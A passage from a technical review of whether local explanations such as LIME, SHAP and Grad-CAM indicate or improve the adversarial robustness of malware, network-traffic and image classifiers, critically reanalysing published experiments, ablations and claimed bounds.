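They tested five detectors on two collections of apps, one with 5,615 malicious samples and the other with 12,735. Four were a linear support vector machine (SVM), an SVM with a curved boundary, a logistic regression and a ridge regression. The fifth, Sec-SVM, is a linear SVM whose training caps the size of every weight. They compared the evenness of the attributions with robustness averaged over attacks that added increasing numbers of features. Evenness correlated strongly with robustness when they calculated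 attributions with integrated gradients or by multiplying the gradient by the input, but evenness calculated from the plain gradient was not a reliable guide to robustness.

For one malicious app, the curved SVM had an evenness of 26% and the attack needed 31 additions, while Sec-SVM had an evenness of 53% and the attack needed 39. For a different app, Sec-SVM had an evenness of 66%, but the attack needed only 31 additions. Evenness may help rank detectors on the same app, but it doesn't predict how many additions an attack needs.

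These attributions also miss the features the attacker adds, because those features are absent from the original sample and multiplying the gradient by the input gives every absent feature a value of zero. The correlation may arise because a detector that spreads its weight over present features also spreads it over absent ones. Sec-SVM is designed to spread its weight evenly, and as one of only five detectors it can strongly influence the result.

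Vora and Samala associate robustness with sparser explanations, whereas Melis and colleagues associate it with more even ones. Both can be right because the attacks differ. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each have 10,000 features, a score of 1 at the input and a weight vector of Euclidean length 1. One puts all its weight on a single feature, and the other spreads it evenly.

| What the budget limits | Margin with one weight of 1 | Margin with 10,000 weights of 0.01 |
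|---|---|---|
| The change in each feature | 1 | 0.01 |
| The total change across features | 1 | 100 |

No pattern of weights indicates general robustness, because spreading the weight makes the classifier a hundred times more robust to one kind of attack and a hundred times less robust to the other.

### Explanations that drift under attack

Another option is to track how explanations change during an attack. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) did this in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* for classifiers that detect phishing addresses and malicious network traffic. Instead of LIME, they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players.

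They compared random forests, which average many decision trees, with XGBoost, which adds up many small corrections from successive trees. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their stability index is

1 − the average over the same budgets of (attribution drift at that budget / drift at the largest budget),

where drift is the average absolute change in the SHAP values. The robustness figures below come from Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The stability figures come from ZOO, which estimates a gradient from small changes to the input.

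| Dataset | Robustness: forest | Robustness: XGBoost | Stability: forest | Stability: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.793 | 0.362 | 0.287 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.184 | 0.299 | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.482 | 0.460 | 0.214 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.492 | 0.438 | 0.140 | 0.056 |

The forest's explanations are more stable on every dataset. The difference is most consistent on UNSW-NB15, the only dataset where they were more stable in all five repetitions with different random seeds. On NF-ToN-IoT, they were more stable in only three. Yet on UNSW-NB15 the forest is the less robust classifier.

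The stability index measures the budgets at which drift happens, regardless of its size. Drift that grows linearly with the budget scores 0.5, and with the ten budgets in this experiment, drift that never decreases scores at least 0.056. XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021 therefore means that its explanations had already reached about their maximum drift at the smallest budget, 0.033 standard deviations. Comparing the absolute amounts of drift would not show which model drifts more, because SHAP reports log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for the forest, as Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge.

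Measured robustness depended heavily on the choice of attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack. A tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so ZOO's estimated gradient is nearly always zero and its changes to the input are effectively random. The explanations still drifted under ZOO. Because an explanation can change under noise that doesn't change the prediction, drift is a poor sign that a classifier is close to failing.

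### Which classes an attacker can reach

In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) search directly for a small, coherent change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to a chosen class. For digits, their method favours changes to neighbouring pixels over scattered ones. The change shows what separates the two classes for that input, and its size, as the method measures it, gives an upper bound on the distance between them.

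Repeating the search for every class gives what they call a tolerance-region confusion matrix. Entry (i, j) is the share of inputs from class i for which the search reached class j within a fixed budget. They calculated the matrix for four classifiers on 100 MNIST images. Converting their vulnerability figures gives the average number of wrong classes, out of nine, that the search reached per image.

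| Classifier | Budget 120 | Budget 350 | Budget 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Decision tree | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 | 2.06 | 2.78 |
| Convolutional network | 2.80 | 7.37 | 9.00 |

The convolutional network was the most accurate on unaltered images but looks by far the most fragile. At the largest budget, the search could alter any image so that the network assigned it to any other class.

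This ranking needs checking, because the search used the convolutional network's own gradients but not those of the other three classifiers. For those, Kuriabov and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the classifier, searched for changes that fooled the imitation, and then checked whether they also fooled the original. This search can miss changes that work on the original but not on the imitation. Such misses are especially likely with tree-based models, because a smooth imitation blurs the sharp thresholds where their outputs jump. XGBoost also looked robust until Rajhans and Khawarey switched to an attack that suited it. Logistic regression has a gradient, so running both kinds of search on it would show how much the imitation misses.

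The matrix is still more informative than an average weight, because it shows which mistakes are close and every entry above zero comes with examples that a person can inspect. But its diagonal doesn't measure robust accuracy. The budget always includes the original image, so an image that the classifier labels correctly counts on the diagonal even if the search can also get the classifier to label it a 3 or an 8.

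### When a nearby boundary is justified

None of these measures shows whether the boundary should be near an input. Chowdhury (2021) came to this question through local surrogates in *Novel Examination of Interpretable Surrogates and Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto. Chowdhury trained small neural networks on points along curves in a plane, such as an S shape, and then used the networks to label the surrounding space. The networks were accurate on the curve, but parts of the boundary ran so close to it that a small step off the curve could change the label.

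Chowdhury fitted small decision trees around individual points to see whether they would reveal a nearby decision boundary. If a network gives every nearby point the same label, the tree has nothing to split, so a tree with splits shows that the boundary passes through the neighbourhood. Chowdhury's thesis concludes that these trees explain the network's local behaviour well, but it bases this on illustrations rather than a measured detection rate.

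A tree can show that a label changes nearby, but not whether the change is a mistake. Suppose one feature separates two classes, with an A at 0, a B at 1 and another A at 10. Any boundary between 0 and 1 must be within 0.5 of one of those points. Requiring a margin of 0.6 around every point would therefore force an error at 0 or 1, although the point at 10 could have a much larger margin. Chowdhury proves that the most accurate classifier and the best classifier under a fixed radius are the same only if the classes are far enough apart for that radius. Chowdhury therefore proposes a radius that adapts to the local data and uses it to generate extra training points.

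Comparing surrogates cannot by itself show whether a classifier is fragile. A classifier whose boundary is close to many inputs may be fragile, or it may have learned that the classes really are close together. Telling which is true requires correct labels for the altered inputs, and a surrogate fitted only to the classifier's outputs cannot provide them.

### Flagging attacked inputs

An explanation could help detect tampering with a particular input even if it isn't very informative about the classifier's overall robustness. In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) trained a detector for such tampering on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For each image, they used SHAP to calculate how much every neuron in the classifier's second-to-last layer contributed to each class. They then trained a second neural network to distinguish the resulting "signatures" of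 ordinary images from those of attacked ones.

Fidel and colleagues reason that an attack can add fragile traces of the target class but cannot easily remove the sturdier features of the original one. In one example, PGD altered an image of a car so that the network classified it as a cat, and the image's signature had features of both classes. They report an AUC of about 97%, with good results on attack methods that the detector had not seen in training.

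An AUC of 97% may not be enough in practice. If the detector's scores for ordinary and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about 85% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, if one image in 1,000 is an attack, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be for real attacks.

A larger concern is the attacker's knowledge, because Fidel and colleagues generated their training attacks against the classifier alone. Good results on an unfamiliar attack of this kind show that the detector isn't tied to one algorithm, but an adaptive attacker would look for an image that fools the classifier and also has an ordinary signature. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (2022) reports that an attacker who adapted to the defences evaded five of them while still fooling the classifier. That result is not a test of SHAP signatures, but it is a good reason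 to treat the 97% as applying only to uninformed attackers.

Even a perfect detector would not change the classifier's decision boundary. It would protect the system by rejecting inputs, so its users would have to decide what to do with the rejected ones.

### The direction of cause

The three MNIST pairs are the clearest evidence here that robust training changes surrogate explanations. The networks in each pair had the same architecture and differed in whether they trained on PGD examples, so the training probably caused the smaller LIME weights. The RobustBench comparison is weaker evidence because those networks also differ in architecture and training data.

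Making the weights smaller would not necessarily make a network robust. Adversarial training penalises errors throughout the perturbation budget, which forces the boundary away from the training points, and smaller weights may be a side effect. Dividing a classifier's scores by ten also shrinks the weights, but it doesn't move the boundary. A training method that rewarded small LIME weights could shrink them in a similar way, and the correlation between small weights and robustness could then disappear among networks trained with it. The same problem applies to readable gradients, which the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence had without being robust.

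The reverse direction does hold for Sec-SVM, whose training caps each weight, typically at 0.25 in the experiments by Melis and colleagues. With that cap, adding one feature can lower an app's score by at most 0.25, so an app with a score of 5 needs at least 20 additions to escape detection. The reverse direction holds here because Sec-SVM is linear, so the weights in its explanation are the classifier's own parameters and the cap applies to every feature the attacker could add. A neural network's LIME weights are estimates fitted to samples of its output, and capping them would not limit how much that output changes where LIME does not sample.

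## Training experiments that use LIME to choose what to suppress

Two papers from a group at the University of South Dakota come closest to testing whether changing a network's LIME weights makes it more robust. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, used LIME to flag parts of the input that a network should rely on less, then retrained the network to suppress them. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, extended the method and added a mathematical argument. Accuracy under attack rose substantially in both papers, but the retraining also included ordinary adversarial training, and neither paper separates the effect of that training from the effect of using LIME.

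### The refinement loop

The loop starts with a network that has had ordinary training. Each round has five steps:

1. Run LIME on a set of images and record the size of each feature's weight.
2. Flag a feature if its LIME weight is above a threshold, if the gradient of the network's output with respect to it is above another threshold, or if its LIME weight varies too much across perturbed copies of the image.
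3. Pool the flagged features from all the images into one set, F.
4. Set the features in F to zero in the training images.
5. Retrain the network to minimise L_task + α·L_adv + λ·L_reg.

L_task is the usual classification loss, L_adv is the loss on FGSM examples, and L_reg is the average squared gradient of the network's output over the features in F. The constants α and λ weight the two extra terms. The loop then runs LIME on the retrained network and repeats until the results settle or robustness reaches a target.

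Nayyem and colleagues want to suppress features that matter to the network but not to the task, such as background artefacts. However, their rule flags any feature with a large enough weight, without testing whether it is relevant to the task. If a network recognises dogs by their heads, the rule flags the heads. Wang and colleagues try to fix this by comparing the network's explanations with those of a well-trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, and targeting only features that the ResNet-50 does not also rely on. This should protect the dog's head. But an ordinary ResNet-50 is easy to fool too, and both networks may rely on the same fragile feature, which the method would then fail to target.

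The other two flags also have problems. LIME weights vary between runs even when the network and the image stay the same, so the instability test may flag features only because LIME drew too few samples. The gradient test doesn't use LIME, so the loop would have something to suppress even without explanations.

Pooling the flags is harder to make sense of. LIME divides each photograph into its own superpixels, so region 7 of one image doesn't correspond to region 7 of the next. If the features are pixel positions instead, the mask blanks out the same positions in every image, whatever they show. And if a single flag is enough to put a position in F, nearly every position will end up there. A position that the rule flags in only 0.1% of images has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of never being flagged across 10,000 images. Neither paper gives the pooling rule, the thresholds, the values of α and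 λ, or the size of the FGSM changes in training, so readers can't tell how much of each image the mask removed.

Nayyem and colleagues present their approach partly as a response to the amount of computation adversarial training needs, but LIME also needs a lot. With 1,000 samples per image, explaining the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once takes 50 million forward passes through the network. Thirty epochs of training on seven-step PGD examples take 12 million forward-and-backward passes. Each of these takes about as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly 36 million forward passes. A single round of LIME on the full training set would therefore take more computation than the PGD training the approach is supposed to improve on.

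### Results on ordinary images

Both papers tested the loop on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and compared the result with a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way. These are the 2024 figures.

| Test | Ordinary training | LIME-guided loop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | about 87% | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM at 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD at 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% |
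| CIFAR-100, unaltered | about 61% | about 55% |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM at 0.03 | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD at 0.01 | 27.61% | 41.41% |

The gain under PGD at 0.03 is large, and PGD lowers accuracy more than FGSM does, as expected when gradients are informative. A perturbation budget of 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255 (0.0314), assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1. The retrained network is very likely more robust than the ordinary one, although neither paper tested it with AutoAttack or a gradient-free attack.

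Ordinary accuracy fell only slightly on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 the network gave about a tenth fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list robustness "without compromising clean accuracy" among their contributions.

The 2026 paper describes a procedure that adds the ResNet-50 and runs LIME on the training data, whereas Nayyem and colleagues ran it on test images in the 2024 paper. Yet all the 2026 CIFAR-10 figures for FGSM and PGD match the 2024 figures to two decimal places, and so do the FGSM figures for CIFAR-100. Only the CIFAR-100 results under PGD at 0.01 differ, at 23.06% for the ordinary network and 41.96% for the refined one. Two separate training runs would almost never agree that closely, so the CIFAR-10 results are probably from one experiment and can't show whether the reference network helps.

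Running LIME on test images is a relatively small concern because LIME doesn't need their labels. Stopping the loop once it reaches a desired robustness would be a larger concern if the same images were used both to decide when to stop and to compute the final score. The 2024 paper does not mention a separate validation set.

### What adversarial training achieves without LIME

The ordinary network in these comparisons had no adversarial training, while the refined network trained on FGSM examples. So the 36-point gain under PGD combines the effects of the FGSM examples, the gradient penalty and the masks. Measuring LIME's contribution would require holding the rest of the training fixed.

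Published results for adversarial training give a rough idea of what to expect without LIME. In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Small networks similar to the ResNet-18 are the most useful for comparison. One comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which trains on one-step FGSM examples but starts each attack at a random point within the budget. Another, from *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), uses a ResNet-18 and improves how training varies the images.

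| Training | Architecture | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-guided loop | ResNet-18 | about 85% | 39.15% (PGD, 0.03) |
| *Fast is better than free* | PreActResNet-18 | 83.34% | 43.21% (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy* | ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% (AutoAttack, 8/255) |
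| Top of the leaderboard | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% (AutoAttack, 8/255) |

AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD alone, and 8/255 is a slightly larger budget than 0.03. The LIME-guided network therefore had the easier test, but it still has the lowest robust accuracy in the table. The ResNet-18 with better augmentation is about as accurate on unaltered images and at least 13 points more accurate under attack.

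(The leader's 73.71% is lower than the 75.28% that Bunzel reported for the most robust model because RobustBench ranks models by the strongest attack known to work on them. Another attack reduced the 75.28% model to 73.10%.)

The comparison with *Fast is better than free* is the most informative, because that method also uses FGSM. It shows that adversarial training that takes little compute can account for the whole reported gain. It doesn't show that LIME contributed nothing, since the networks differ in training time and many other details. A tuned recipe could beat the LIME-based training loop even if LIME improved the loop's results.

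One argument in LIME's favour is that the LIME-guided network kept 39% accuracy under PGD, without the collapse that Mądry and colleagues saw after FGSM training. If something in the training loop prevented the collapse, the gradient penalty is a likely candidate, because it discourages the sharp local changes that make a one-step attack misleading. But the penalty might have worked just as well on randomly chosen features. The collapse also doesn't happen in every FGSM run, and it depends on the training budget, which neither paper gives.

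A fairly simple ablation could settle this by training the same ResNet-18 on FGSM examples alone, then adding the mask and the penalty with F chosen at random, and then with F chosen by LIME. If the LIME version beat the random version at the same size of F, the difference would measure the explanations' contribution. Another run with the penalty on every pixel would show whether choosing features helps at all. The 2026 paper's conclusion refers to ablation studies, but the paper doesn't report any, and neither paper appears to have a later version that does.

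### Masking on its own

An experiment by some of the same researchers gives indirect evidence about the masks. In *Explainability-Driven Defense*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) masked training images using Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients and activations to produce a heatmap of the image regions behind a class's score. They then retrained a network with six convolutional layers on the masked images, without any adversarial training.

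Their difference-based mask is closest to the 2026 LIME method. It dims regions that the network relies on but a ResNet-50 does not. On CIFAR-10, the mask lowered accuracy under PGD from 8.91% to 8.26% at a budget of 0.01, and accuracy was zero with or without the mask at every budget from 0.02 to 0.1. FGSM accuracy improved slightly, for example from 7.34% to 8.51% at 0.03. A mask that keeps only the most active regions helped against PGD at 0.01 and 0.02 but failed at larger budgets.

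A third mask, which blurs the less active regions, left accuracy under PGD at about chance level. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the masked network scored about 10% at all ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. The ordinary network fell to zero from 0.02 onwards, and Wang, Uddin and colleagues call the difference a significant improvement. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the masked network scored about 1%. A network that gave every image the same label would produce exactly these results, and no attack could lower them. A robust network's accuracy would start higher and decline as the budget grew.

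These networks had a different architecture, and Grad-CAM may choose worse regions than LIME. Still, if masking were the main source of the LIME-guided network's robustness, it would probably have had at least a modest effect under PGD here. It did not have one, so FGSM training and the gradient penalty are much more likely to explain the jump from 2.81% to 39.15%.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

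Both LIME papers also report strong results on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions, but these figures are inconsistent. Nayyem and colleagues report about 70% accuracy for the refined network on corrupted images without an attack, yet under PGD at 0.01 they report 90.72% for images with altered brightness and 89.32% for those with speckle noise.

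The attacked and unattacked figures must come from different networks or different images, because an attack can't make a network 20 points more accurate on the same images. PGD changes an image to increase the loss, so it might occasionally correct a wrong answer by accident, but not for one image in five. The attacked accuracy is also higher than the 85% that the refined network achieved on clean, unattacked CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network shows the same pattern, with 73.79% accuracy on the brightness-altered images under PGD at 0.01, compared with 44.06% on clean images under the same attack.

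The most likely explanation is that the networks in the attack tests had trained on corrupted images. Neither LIME paper states this, but Wang, Uddin and colleagues used 90,000 CIFAR-10-C images for training and 20,000 for testing in their Grad-CAM experiments. Researchers normally keep CIFAR-10-C for testing, to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it has not seen.

Splitting the collection this way could also put versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets. CIFAR-10-C has 950,000 images, made by applying 19 corruptions at five severities to the same 10,000 photographs. A random training set of 90,000 images would contain about nine versions of each photograph, and only about one test image in 10,000 would show a photograph missing from it. A network could therefore score well by remembering the photographs. Assigning each photograph to either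 training or testing would avoid this, but the Grad-CAM paper mentions balancing only the types of corruption. If the LIME experiments used a similar split, their CIFAR-10-C results are not evidence about unfamiliar data.

The detailed results in the 2026 paper contain a further warning. It lists twelve corruptions, and the refined network's average accuracy at 0.03 is 82.45% under FGSM and 60.44% under PGD. For fog, the figures are quite different:

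| Budget | Fog, FGSM | Fog, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57.69% | 34.31% |
| 0.02 | 57.08% | 7.42% |
| 0.03 | 57.48% | 2.01% |

Tripling the budget did not change the effect of FGSM, but PGD reduced accuracy almost to zero. On foggy images, at least, the network learned to resist little beyond the FGSM attack it trained against. Mądry and colleagues described this overfitting to FGSM, and LIME-guided suppression did not prevent it.

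### The claimed lower bound

Wang and colleagues also derive what they call a lower bound on the smallest change that can alter a prediction. Write f_k(x) for the network's score for class k, and y for the predicted class. Their bound is

smallest change ≥ min over j ≠ y of [f_y(x) − f_j(x)] / ‖u‖_q,

where u is the gradient of f_y with every entry in F replaced by zero, and ‖·‖_q is the dual norm. It resembles the margin formula for a linear classifier. The idea is that suppressing the flagged features shrinks the denominator and so widens the margin.

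The derivation first replaces each score with its linear approximation at the input. Hölder's inequality, which extends the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to other measures of distance, then gives the smallest change to the input that could close the gap between two classes' scores. This result is exact for a linear network but only an estimate for any other, because the derivation does not limit how far the scores depart from their linear approximations.

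The next step fails even for linear networks, because small gradients can add up. Wang and colleagues assume that refinement has made each flagged gradient small, and leave the flagged gradients out. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, the predicted class leads by 0.05, and its score has a gradient of 0.001 for every input, while the runner-up's score is constant. If every input can move by up to r, the lead can shrink by 3.072r, so the true margin is 0.05/3.072, or about 0.016. Now suppose 2,072 of the inputs are flagged. The formula counts only the other 1,000 and gives a margin of 0.05, which implies that the classifier is safe at a budget of 0.03, where an attack would easily succeed. If every input were flagged, the denominator would be zero and the formula would imply safety against changes of any size.

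The denominator contains a separate error. The derivation uses the gradient of the difference f_y − f_j, but the final formula keeps only the gradient of f_y. If the runner-up's score f_j rises as fast as the top score f_y falls, this error alone doubles the claimed margin.

For a linear network with a limit on the change in each feature, a correct version would divide the lead by ‖u‖₁ + |F|·s. Here u comes from the gradient of the difference, |F| is the number of flagged features, and s is the largest gradient any of them can have. In the example this gives 0.016 again. A nonlinear network would also need a bound on its curvature. The corrected formula supports the claim that smaller gradients widen the margin if the lead stays the same and gradients don't grow elsewhere. It holds for any set of features with small gradients, whether or not LIME chose them.

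### Adding saliency maps to adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, come closer to measuring what an explanation adds. Their method, EGAT, uses saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influence a prediction, instead of LIME. By default the maps come from Grad-CAM. The training loss has four parts:

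- the usual classification loss;
- an adversarial term, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its PGD-altered copy, and between their saliency maps;
- an explanation term, which rewards saliency maps that match a guide map;
- a regulariser, which blends pairs of images from the same class and asks for correct predictions, consistent maps and concise maps.

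The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues chose it to avoid marking objects by hand, arguing that it captures contrast and outlines. It is a crude guide because it assigns high importance to bright pixels, so for a black dog on snow, it would direct the network towards the snow.

Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two collections of photographs. VLCS has five kinds of object in images from four sources, and Terra Incognita has animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations. The main test was ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.02. They compared EGAT with several methods, including ordinary training, a penalty on input gradients, two methods designed for unfamiliar data, and one that drops the most salient features during training. EGAT was the most robust in all eight domains, often by a wide margin. On LabelMe, one of the VLCS sources, it kept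 55.66% accuracy under attack, while no competing method reached 8%. They report a 37% gain in accuracy under attack with 16% more training time.

The competing methods do not include standard PGD training. One of them, DMADA, has an adversarial component, but under attack it did about as badly as ordinary training in most domains. Beating these methods is therefore weak evidence that the explanations help. The paper's ablation is much more informative because it removes only the explanation term and keeps the other three parts.

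| Domain | Ordinary training | EGAT without the explanation term | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.51% | 97.34% | 98.23% |
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
| Location 100 | 12.13% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

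Without the explanation term, accuracy under attack is higher in five domains, equal in one and lower in two. It averages 58.1%, compared with 56.5% for the full method. Almost all of the gain over ordinary training comes from the other parts of the loss. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training without the explanation term may be a reasonable choice for anyone who doesn't need the explanations.

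The reduced version still penalises saliency maps that change under attack, so it isn't pure adversarial training. That penalty might help, but the ablation doesn't test it. Without the adversarial term, the remaining parts had a limited benefit. At Location 38, accuracy under attack was 36.22%, well above the 9.82% of ordinary training, but at Location 46 it was only 4.35%. The image-blending regulariser was also active in these runs, so even the Location 38 result may not be due to the explanation term.

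The explanation term did raise accuracy on unaltered LabelMe images from about 74% to 78.74%, with smaller gains in most other domains. It improved the explanations in four domains and worsened them in the other four, as measured by how far the network's confidence falls when the highlighted regions are removed.

Better guide maps did make the network more robust to natural shifts between image sources. When Chen and colleagues replaced the greyscale maps with hand-labelled ones, accuracy on images from sources the network had not trained on rose from 46.59% to 56.80% for VOC2007 and from 39.04% to 45.44% for SUN09. These images were unattacked, so the gains don't show robustness to attacks.

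### Fragile features inside the object

All these methods assume that a network is easy to fool because it relies on the wrong parts of the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a reason to doubt this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, where they argued that ordinary images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. In one experiment, they altered images slightly so that a network assigned them to another class, then labelled them with that class, although the new labels looked wrong to a person. A second network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary test images with correct labels, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about the classes.

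If that is right, "spurious" and "fragile" are different properties. A cow's grassy background is a spurious cue, but an attacker limited to small changes can't easily turn it into a beach. A faint texture in the cow's coat may be a good clue to its class but easy to reverse. The texture also shares pixels with the coat's colour and outline, so a mask can't remove it without removing them too.

LIME cannot separate robust and fragile cues that share a region. Suppose a region of an image has two cues that usually indicate the correct class: its brightness b, which is 0.2 above mid-grey for that class, and a faint checkerboard of strength c = 0.01. The network's score is b + 30c = 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.03 can move c to −0.02, which reduces the score to 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and flips the prediction. A network that used only brightness would have a score of 0.2, which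 the same attacker could lower only to 0.17. LIME gives the whole region a single weight of 0.5, so training can only mask both cues or keep both.

The same objection applies to the mathematical argument for EGAT. Chen and colleagues assume that object features and background features are separate inputs and that the label depends only on the object. They then bound how much the prediction can change when only the background changes, and claim that the result also covers adversarial examples. But a PGD attack also changes the object's pixels, and the bound does not cover those changes.

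The best defense of the LIME-guided loop is that it uses FGSM training and a gradient penalty as well as masks. In the example, the network is thirty times as sensitive to the checkerboard as to brightness. Both methods act directly on that sensitivity, so they can reduce the checkerboard's influence while leaving the region visible. The objection therefore holds against region masks but doesn't show that the whole loop must fail. However, this defense weakens the case for using LIME, because FGSM training and the gradient penalty need only gradients, which are available without running it.

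Explanations might still help by identifying the background. An attacker can change background pixels too, so a network that ignored them would leave the attacker fewer useful pixels to change. For a linear score, if half of the summed absolute weights are on the background, removing them while keeping the score the same doubles the margin. The argument about fragile features doesn't rule out such a gain. Testing for it would require accurate object masks, adversarial training with and without them, and a strong attack on both networks. Chen and colleagues had hand-labelled maps but report results for them only on unattacked images.

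## Training experiments that control the local linear model directly

Several groups have trained networks to have small slopes, more linear losses or more stable explanations without using LIME, and some then measured robust accuracy. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022. It tests whether the classifier's linear behaviour around an input, which a local surrogate estimates, is worth controlling.

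### Penalising the gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to minimise

loss + λ · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to the input‖₂².

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the penalty in 1992 under the name "double backpropagation". Ross and Doshi-Velez tested it as a defence on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many fonts), mainly against FGSM.

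The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made to fool other networks. Adversarial training with FGSM at a budget of 0.3 sometimes did slightly better against perturbations up to that size, but the penalty generally did better against larger ones. However, the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to examples made specifically for them, which are the ones that matter for robust accuracy.

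In a small study with 11 people, the altered images that fooled the penalised networks were more convincing to humans. On MNIST, participants judged that 16.4% of these images looked most like the attacker's target digit, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. This suggests the attack had to make more meaningful changes, but the study didn't include adversarially trained networks.

*An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019) gave a harder test to a related penalty, which shrinks the gradients of all the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. On CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 2.51% with a light penalty and 11.23% with a heavier one. The heavier penalty reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 95.00%, for an ordinary network, to 78.93%. An adversarially trained network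 with similar accuracy on unaltered images (76.04%) kept 38.4% under the same attack.

A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, so the loss can still rise steeply a little further away. The gradient of the loss also depends on the network's confidence. If a network is very confident in the right answer, its loss is close to zero and nearly flat, even if the decision boundary is nearby.

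Multiplying the lender's score from the first section by ten shows the effect. Suppose the applicant at (2, 1, 1) should get the loan and the loss is log(1 + e^(−score)), the usual choice for two classes. The margin is 0.6 in every feature, so an attack with a budget of 0.7 succeeds.

| | Original score | Score × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the applicant | 3 | 30 |
| Margin | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Rise in loss that the gradient predicts at budget 0.7 | 0.17 | about 3 × 10⁻¹² |
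| Actual worst loss at budget 0.7 | 0.97 | 5.0 |

The gradient penalty for this applicant falls almost to zero, although no decision has changed. The penalty rises for applicants close to the boundary. For one with an original score of 0.1, the length of the gradient increases from 1.4 to 8.1. The penalty therefore discourages scaling up the scores only if the training data include enough borderline or misclassified cases.

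Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the extreme case in networks trained by defensive distillation, a different defence that, in their tests, multiplied the scores by 50 after training. On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients vanished, so FGSM usually left the images unchanged. Adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled ones.

### The gap between the loss and its linear approximation

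Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, added what the gradient misses. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at x and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient. They define the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget as

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The loss after any change δ equals its starting value, plus the rise that the gradient predicts, plus an error of at most γ. If every feature can move by up to ε, the gradient can predict a rise of at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, so

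worst loss within the budget ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ(ε, x).

With two classes, the prediction is correct whenever the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. For the lender's original score and a budget of 0.5, the three terms are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.31. Their sum before rounding is about 0.47, so the applicant is safe. At a budget of 0.7, the gap rises to 0.76 and the total to 0.97, which is above the 0.69 limit. If the score is ten times larger, the gap at 0.7 is 5.0, so the danger shows up in the gap even though it didn't in the gradient.

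The lender's score is perfectly linear, so the gap comes entirely from the loss. The loss is nearly flat for confident correct answers and steep for wrong ones, so it must bend when a steep score crosses the boundary within the budget. Qin and colleagues derive more generally that, for the usual classification loss, a small gap also limits the slope, apart from an approximation error. Penalising non-linearity in the loss is therefore stricter than requiring a linear score.

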